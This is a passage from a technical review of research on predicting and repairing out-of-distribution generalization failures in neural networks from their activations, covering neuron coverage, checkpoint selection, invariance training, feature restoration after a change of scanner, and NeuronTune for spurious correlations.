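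This need not conflict with Huang, Tao and colleagues' finding that the variables a language model uses to solve a task predict its errors better than other activations do, because the two groups were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues were predicting whether one model would answer a particular question correctly, so they needed a signal that changes when the model's reasoning goes wrong. Whether a model has a certain head doesn't change from question to question, so it can help to distinguish one model from another but not one model's right answers from its wrong ones. A side effect may be enough to distinguish models.

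A side effect is a reliable sign of a rule only as long as the two occur together. Li and colleagues could check this because they had trained many models and tested each one on OOD data. They also knew both rules in advance. Someone with a single large language model has neither advantage, and the ways the model might generalize are far harder to list. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting generalization failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

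The ablations also show that a causal test can mislead when it is run only on familiar data. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, which might suggest that the heads hardly matter, but they matter a great deal on OOD strings. The effects on familiar and OOD strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

### Choosing a checkpoint by neuron coverage

Image researchers often have to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different points in training. They usually keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out images similar to those used in training.

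Liu and colleagues tried NAC instead. As an OOD detector, NAC measures how common a new input's neuron states were in training. To score a whole network, they measured how much of each neuron's full range of states the training data covered, then averaged this over the neurons. They hypothesized that a network with more coverage has fewer untested states in which errors could arise.

They tested this on four image datasets, each divided into four domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each domain. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the checkpoints' OOD accuracy, multiplied by 100. It also shows the OOD accuracy of the checkpoint each score selected and of the best checkpoint.

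| Network | Correlation: validation | Correlation: NAC | Accuracy: validation | Accuracy: NAC | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.52 | 62.45 | 61.77% | 62.47% | 64.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.74 | 50.02 | 68.34% | 68.51% | 70.65% |
| ViT-T/16 | 62.18 | 65.67 | 61.19% | 61.73% | 63.46% |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.85 | 41.46 | 73.03% | 74.10% | 76.16% |

NAC improved the correlation most for ViT-B/16, but the selected checkpoint's accuracy rose by only 1.07 percentage points, about a third of the possible gain. For ResNet-50, it rose by 0.17 points. A higher correlation also doesn't guarantee a better checkpoint, because selection uses only the top-ranked one. With ResNet-18 on PACS, NAC's correlation was 5.45 higher than validation accuracy's, but NAC selected a slightly worse checkpoint.

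NAC did worst with ResNet-50 on VLCS, another of the four collections. Its correlation was 28.68, compared with 31.43 for validation accuracy, and the checkpoint selected with NAC was 1.29 points less accurate. Accuracy fell in two of the 16 combinations of network and collection, including this one, so NAC seems to produce small gains more often than losses.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the correlations were low partly because each collection has so few test domains. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with 323 domains, the correlation rose as they included more of the OOD images. Ranking checkpoints by age would be another useful check, because if OOD accuracy tends to rise during training, any score that also rises will correlate with it.

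### The shape of a class's activations

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, also used only familiar images, but measured how each class's penultimate-layer activations spread out. One measure, effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a class's activations vary, weighted mostly toward the images that matter for separating that class from others. The other, utility, is low when a network has compressed its classes in ways that do little to separate them.

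Low values of both measures predicted poor transfer to new classes. The researchers tested transfer by freezing a network and training a new final layer. They interpret low values as a sign that the network has become too specialized and relies on few features.

A further test used ImageNet networks that each came with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. When the two measures gave a clear result, they correctly predicted which set would transfer better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. Many of the measures' mistakes involved the two largest vision transformers, where the measures were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

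The advantage did not extend to corrupted images of familiar classes, where accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor. The choice of measure therefore depends on the type of shift, which a developer may not know in advance.

### Using five images from the new data

A few unlabelled examples of the new data can provide some of this missing information. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) select a checkpoint by comparing how a network's activations on familiar and new images change during training.

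At each checkpoint, they run both sets of images through the network and summarize each layer's activations with four numbers, such as the average activation and the average squared activation. Over training, each number traces one curve for the familiar images and another for the new ones. If the curves move together, the method assumes that further training is helping on both. If they move in opposite directions, it assumes that further training is harming performance on the new data. To find the turning point, it looks for the checkpoint with the highest score:

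score = (share of training before) × (correlation before) − (share of training after) × (correlation after)

If the curves have a correlation of 0.9 over the first 60% of training and −0.8 over the rest, the score at the 60% point is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. In a deep network, the method finds a turning point for each layer and averages them, giving more weight to layers whose curves diverge more strongly.

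Guiroy and colleagues tested this on ConvNeXt-L, a network with about 200 million parameters trained on ImageNet, using five new images at a time. The first four datasets below share classes with ImageNet. For the other four, the researchers trained a new final layer on the new classes.

| New data | Accuracy: validation | Accuracy: Neural Coherence | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.75% | 36.34% | 37.72% |
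| ImageNet-R | 34.08% | 34.32% | 35.32% |
| ImageNet-A | 14.58% | 14.45% | 14.58% |
| ObjectNet | 36.55% | 36.51% | 36.55% |
| Food-101 | 41.72% | 43.80% | 44.45% |
| iNaturalist | 19.46% | 21.13% | 21.40% |
| PlantNet-300K | 35.08% | 35.08% | 35.08% |
| EuroSAT | 74.87% | 74.53% | 74.87% |

On Food-101 and iNaturalist, Neural Coherence achieved most of the possible gain. On four of the datasets, selecting by validation accuracy already gave the best checkpoint, and Neural Coherence did at most 0.34 points worse. On the four datasets tested with fewer images, Neural Coherence chose better checkpoints using one unlabelled image than could be chosen by measuring accuracy on 20 labelled ones.

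The small losses are partly a result of the design. Guiroy and colleagues assume that the best checkpoint for the new data never comes later than the best one for familiar data, and they designed the method to stay close to the best familiar-data checkpoint when the curves diverge little. The method therefore can't select a later checkpoint, even if more training would help on the new task. They also assume that accuracy on the new data rises to a single peak and then falls.

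### Paths through the network

Some researchers argue that activations are the wrong thing to measure, because very different weighted contributions from earlier neurons can give a neuron the same total input. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore examine the contributions. They use "path" to mean a single connection between two layers.

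For each image, the method marks a connection as significant if its contribution exceeds a threshold based on the neuron's total input. It then records how often each connection is significant for each class and compares these frequencies between classes using the KL divergence. A high average divergence means that different classes use different connections.

They tested whether this class separation could distinguish a normally trained InceptionV3, an image classifier, from a copy trained on ImageNet with randomly shuffled labels. The second network can only memorize its training images. For comparison, they measured the average distance between the activations of different classes.

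| InceptionV3 | Separation of paths | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.008 | 13.6 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.012 | 29.6 |
| Trained on normal labels | 0.365 | 15.7 |

The path measure easily identified the normally trained network, while the activation distance was highest for the network that had memorized random labels. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, path separation fell to 0.064 in the normally trained network and also fell in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

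The comparison is not a fair test of activations, however. Raw distances grow with the scale of the activations, which can differ between networks for reasons unrelated to how well they separate classes. A network trained on random labels would also be immediately obvious from its validation accuracy. Khaitan and Banerjee did not test whether path separation can rank useful networks by their OOD accuracy, so for now the measure describes the effect of a shift but has not been shown to predict it.

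Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, using circuits, small subnetworks that produce the prediction for a class. They extracted a circuit for each class in each training domain. A network's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. A network scores high if it recognizes dogs in photographs and paintings with much the same circuit, and horses with a different one.

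Across 48 networks trained on PACS, the circuit score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.73 for validation accuracy and 0.58 for CKA, a standard measure of similarity between activations. The circuit score also beat validation accuracy on two larger collections. But the researchers describe computing CKA on vectors derived from the circuits, so the 0.58 doesn't show how well CKA would have done on the original activations. The 48 networks also had very different designs and training methods, which probably makes them easier to rank than checkpoints from a single run.

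Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of domains grows, but their proof assumes that networks with higher OOD accuracy also have higher scores, which is the main point in question. The score also needs training data from several domains. With only one domain, its correlation with OOD accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

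## Whether changing neuron behaviour repairs the failure

A forecast can work even if the neuron activity it uses does not affect the model's answers, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found in their question models. Repair is a stricter test because, if unusual neuron behaviour causes an error, restoring the usual behaviour should remove it. But most repairs retrain part of the network, and retraining can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

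### Neurons that recognize a car from any angle

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained image networks to identify both a car's model and the viewpoint. The training images included every car model and every viewpoint, but not every combination. For example, a network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to recognize a Thunderbird from the side.

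Their hypothesis is that this requires neurons that respond to one category from any viewpoint. To measure this, they average each neuron's activations for every combination of category and viewpoint and scale the results to run from 0 to 1. The neuron's preferred category is the one with the highest average. Selectivity compares that average with the average for the other categories, using the formula given earlier. The other two scores are:

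invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activation for the preferred category across viewpoints)

specialization = √(selectivity × invariance)

Here are two imaginary neurons that both prefer the Thunderbird.

| Neuron | Front | Angled | Side | Average for other cars | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

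The neurons are equally selective, but B would not help recognize a Thunderbird from the side. For neurons that are more selective for viewpoint than for category, the two roles are swapped.

Madan and colleagues increased the number of combinations in the training data while keeping the number of images fixed. Accuracy rose substantially on unseen combinations but fell somewhat on familiar ones. The median specialization score in the final convolutional layer also rose, and invariance changed much more than selectivity.

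Training separate networks for category and viewpoint had a similar effect. On unseen combinations, they did much better than a single network trained on both tasks, even with an eighth as many neurons, and their neurons were more specialized. In MIT's *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, Xavier Boix, one of the researchers, explains that some neurons in a shared network become "diluted" and are more likely to get confused.

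Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. More varied data can change everything a network learns, so specialized neurons might be a by-product of better training. The scores also use activations for all the combinations, apparently including the unseen ones. If a neuron responds to a Thunderbird from an unseen angle much as it does from a familiar one, the network will probably recognize the car. The score therefore partly measures how well the network handles unseen combinations, which is what it is supposed to explain.

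A network's accuracy on familiar images does not indicate whether it has invariant neurons. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) reports that accuracy on familiar orientations was at its ceiling regardless of how invariant the neurons were.

### Training networks to be more invariant

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, changed how networks train and measured the effect on both accuracy and specialization. They tried three changes:

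- Late stopping continues training for up to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, long after accuracy on familiar images has levelled off.
- Tuned batch normalization changes how quickly the network updates its running averages of each unit's activity.
- An invariance loss penalizes the distance between the activations that two training images of the same category produce in the last ReLU layer.

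Only the invariance loss acts directly on the neurons' responses. Sakai and colleagues tested each change on a ResNet-18 in 12 settings, using four datasets with three levels of training variety each. Late stopping produced the largest gain in OOD accuracy, 22.2 percentage points.

| Training change | Settings where specialization rose | Accuracy also rose | Accuracy rose without higher specialization |
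|---|---|---|---|
| Late stopping | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tuned batch normalization | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance loss | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that specialization strongly drives the gains. They also write that increases in the specialization score "precede" the improvements in accuracy, but the table compares average results after training, so it doesn't show which came first. Accuracy rose in 88% of the cases where specialization rose and in 60% of the others. Even if the 36 cases were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and they aren't independent because they share datasets.

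The correlation between specialization and OOD accuracy was 0.891 across all datasets and levels of variety combined. Much of it could arise because more varied data raises both, as Madan and colleagues had already found.

The invariance loss is the best evidence that activations play a causal role in the failure, because it changes them deliberately and accuracy rose in 11 of 12 settings. But it also retrains the layers that produce the activations, so it may improve those layers in other ways. A useful comparison would be an equally strong penalty that doesn't encourage invariance.

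Combining all three changes gave worse results than ordinary training in 7 of the 12 settings, which is some evidence against the idea that they all work by strengthening the same mechanism. The researchers also tuned each method using its OOD accuracy in a separate trial, which a developer without OOD data couldn't do.

### Restoring activations after a change of scanner

In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) try to restore a network's usual activations after a shift. They focus on measurement shift, in which the objects stay the same but the measuring equipment or conditions change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The features the network learned should still be enough to identify the objects, if it can extract those features from the new images.

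Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way. Then record a histogram of each penultimate neuron's activations on the training data, and another for each logit. The method no longer needs the training images after this.
2. Run unlabelled images from the new source through the network and compute the same histograms.
3. Measure the mismatch for each neuron as ½KL(P, Q) + ½KL(Q, P), where P is the old histogram and Q is the new one. Add up the mismatches for all the neurons and logits.
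4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total, leaving the final layer fixed. Start with the earliest block of layers, train it for several passes through the data, then allow the next block to change as well, and so on.

The histograms use "soft" bins, so an activation near a boundary counts partly towards the bins on both sides. This makes the mismatch change smoothly as the weights change, which gradient-based training requires.

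Eastwood and colleagues start with the early layers because they expect changes such as blur or brightness to affect simple features first. If the early layers can extract the same edges as before, the later layers shouldn't need to change. Adjusting every layer at once can destroy useful structure in the later ones.

In one example, a first-layer filter detected horizontal edges in white characters on a black background. When the characters were pink on green, it still responded to patterns of light and dark but no longer picked out horizontal edges. After the researchers matched the first layer's histograms, the patches that most strongly activated the filter looked like horizontal edges again. Deephys displays changes in tuning like these.

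The table compares the full method with two simpler ones. "New normalization" only replaces the batch normalization statistics with ones from the new images.

| Shifted data | No repair | New normalization | Matching, all layers at once | Matching, early layers first | Accuracy without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, all shifts | 29.5% | 46.2% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
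| Handwritten characters, most severe shift | 3.8% | 3.7% | 15.3% | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 80.4% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 95.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 36.4% | 56.6% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 55.8% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 99.3% |

The recovery on the most severe character shift is remarkable because the network had been close to guessing among 47 classes and received no new labels. On the hospital images, new normalization alone provided 28 of the 34 points gained, so most of that failure seems to have come from a fairly simple fault, activations with the wrong average or spread.

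These results are stronger causal evidence than the correlations with specialization, because accuracy returns when the method brings activations closer to normal. But matching the overall histograms doesn't prove that each image produces its old activations again. Eastwood and colleagues could check this for the characters because they had clean and shifted versions of the same images. The repair reduced the average distance between the two sets of activations from 3.2 to 1.2.

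The same check shows that accuracy can improve without much restoration. An alternative method, which trains the network to give confident and varied answers, raised accuracy on the characters to 70.3% but reduced the distance only to 2.9. A network may therefore recover by learning new features, so better accuracy alone does not confirm that the old ones have returned.

### When matching makes things worse

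Matching assumes that the new data should produce the same mixture of activations as the old data. This assumption can fail if the class proportions change.

Suppose half the training images are cats and half are dogs, and a neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. Its stored histogram is half ones and half zeros. A new camera takes 100 pictures, 10 of cats and 90 of dogs. Only 10 pictures activate the neuron, so the histograms differ and the method adjusts the neuron, even if the network still works perfectly. To match the stored histogram exactly, the method would have to make the neuron activate for 40 of the dogs. If the network classified pictures by this neuron, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 60%.

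Matching the logits to their stored histograms doesn't solve the problem of changed class proportions, because those histograms reflect the proportions in the training data. A specialist hospital, for example, may see far more tumours than the hospital that supplied the training images. The corrupted CIFAR tests wouldn't reveal this problem, since their classes remain equally common.

Eastwood and colleagues also acknowledge that matching each neuron separately may not restore the right combinations of activations. They used labelled images from the new source to select models, and note that such labels are rarely available in practice. The method isn't meant for networks that rely on spurious features, because restoring those features would restore the fault.

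### Choosing which parts to update

Starting with the early layers is a sensible default, but some shifts affect other layers more. In *Unit-level surprise in neural networks*, Eastwood, Mason and Williams (2022) propose using the surprise of individual units to choose which few parameters to update. Roughly, a unit is surprising if its activations are unlikely given its usual behaviour. Updating only a few parameters should let a network adapt quickly and keep most of what it has learned.

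They tested this only in simple settings. They also hoped to train networks in separable modules, so that a shift would require changing only a few, but they discuss this as a challenge and don't demonstrate it. A surprising unit may also be the wrong one to change, because it may only be passing on a disturbance from an earlier layer.

### Switching off neurons associated with errors

If a network relies on a spurious feature, the repair should remove the feature's influence. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, do this by switching off neurons that are more active when the network is wrong. For each neuron and class, they compute:

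spuriousness score = median activation on misclassified examples − median activation on correctly classified ones

NeuronTune scores each neuron by how much higher its median activation is on a class's misclassified examples than on its correctly classified ones. For example, a water-detecting neuron with a median of 0.8 on misclassified landbirds and 0.1 on correctly classified ones scores 0.7. NeuronTune sets a neuron to zero if its score is positive for any class, then retrains the final layer on equal numbers of examples from each class, and repeats both steps during training. Unlike many earlier methods, it doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, such as whether each bird is on land or water.

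The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the network is least accurate. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The other two datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, contain text. The spurious feature is negation words in MultiNLI and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments.

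| Dataset | Worst group: original | Worst group: retrained only | Worst group: neurons off and retrained | Average accuracy: original | Average accuracy: neurons off and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% | 95.6% | 92.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% | 89.2% |

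The "retrained only" column shows how much of each gain came from retraining rather than from switching off neurons. On CelebA, retraining alone added about 7 points and switching off neurons added another 29. On Waterbirds, each contributed about half of the gain. On CivilComments, retraining provided 24 of the 25 points, so that gain is almost no evidence that switching off neurons helps. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.6 points.

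Partly suppressing the neurons didn't improve worst-group accuracy. In a CelebA test that used some of the validation data for retraining, worst-group accuracy was 73.0% with no suppression, 71.5% with the neurons at a fifth of their normal activation, and 87.3% with them at zero. The final layer can compensate for an activation that is five times smaller by making the weight on it five times larger, but no weight can restore an activation of zero.

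Zheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that the method brings a network closer to an unbiased one. The improvement comes from a larger weight on the features that define the class, while the final weight on the spurious feature does not change. The theory therefore supports the repair but does not show that it removes the original fault.

Individual neurons may not be the best units to switch off. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tested NeuronTune after whitening the activations, which replaces them with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. Each coordinate generally combines several neurons. On Waterbirds, whitening gave better worst-group accuracy than standardizing each neuron separately, but on MultiNLI it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

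### Whether repair has to cost accuracy

The neurons that NeuronTune switches off usually respond to both spurious and useful features, which helps explain why average accuracy falls. In a toy problem, however, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) found that a network learned the spurious and useful features in separate subnetworks, and kept the spurious subnetwork even after learning the useful feature. Removing only the spurious subnetwork might therefore do little harm to average accuracy.

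*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports that mild editing raised both the average accuracy and the accuracy for each class on MetaShift, an image dataset. Very strong editing corrupted the model. The method worked less well on CelebA, where the spurious and useful features were harder to separate.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) switches off sparse autoencoder features that are more active when a known spurious feature is present. One version seeks the best result for the worst-performing group while lowering accuracy in other groups by no more than 4%. The method needs labels for the spurious feature, whereas NeuronTune does not.

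### The comparison with random neurons

Zheng and colleagues do not report switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to know how much of the gain on CelebA depends on choosing the right ones. Removing any large group of neurons leaves the final layer with fewer features to fit, which might itself reduce that layer's dependence on the spurious feature.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) used random neurons as a control, although it studied language models and not spurious features. Switching off neurons chosen for their importance to science or mathematics questions lowered accuracy much more than switching off random ones. Switching off the neurons chosen for science also lowered accuracy on mathematics, but switching off those chosen for mathematics had little effect on science.

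*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few neurons memorize the rare training images in Waterbirds. Switching off up to three channels of a ResNet-50 changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points on the rare groups, compared with at most 2.15 on the common ones. Switching off random neurons would be a useful comparison.

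However, the network was only 48% and 70% accurate on the two rare groups to begin with, and over 97% accurate on the common ones. Many of the rare images were probably close to the boundary between the classes, where almost any disturbance could change the answer. You et al. also replaced the chosen neurons' weights with random values and added noise to them, with broadly similar results, but both checks disturb the same neurons.

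You and colleagues found that accuracy on rare groups in the test set stayed relatively stable when they altered these neurons. They take this as evidence that the neurons store particular training images. The result also means that switching the neurons off would do little to correct the network's errors on new photographs of waterbirds on land.
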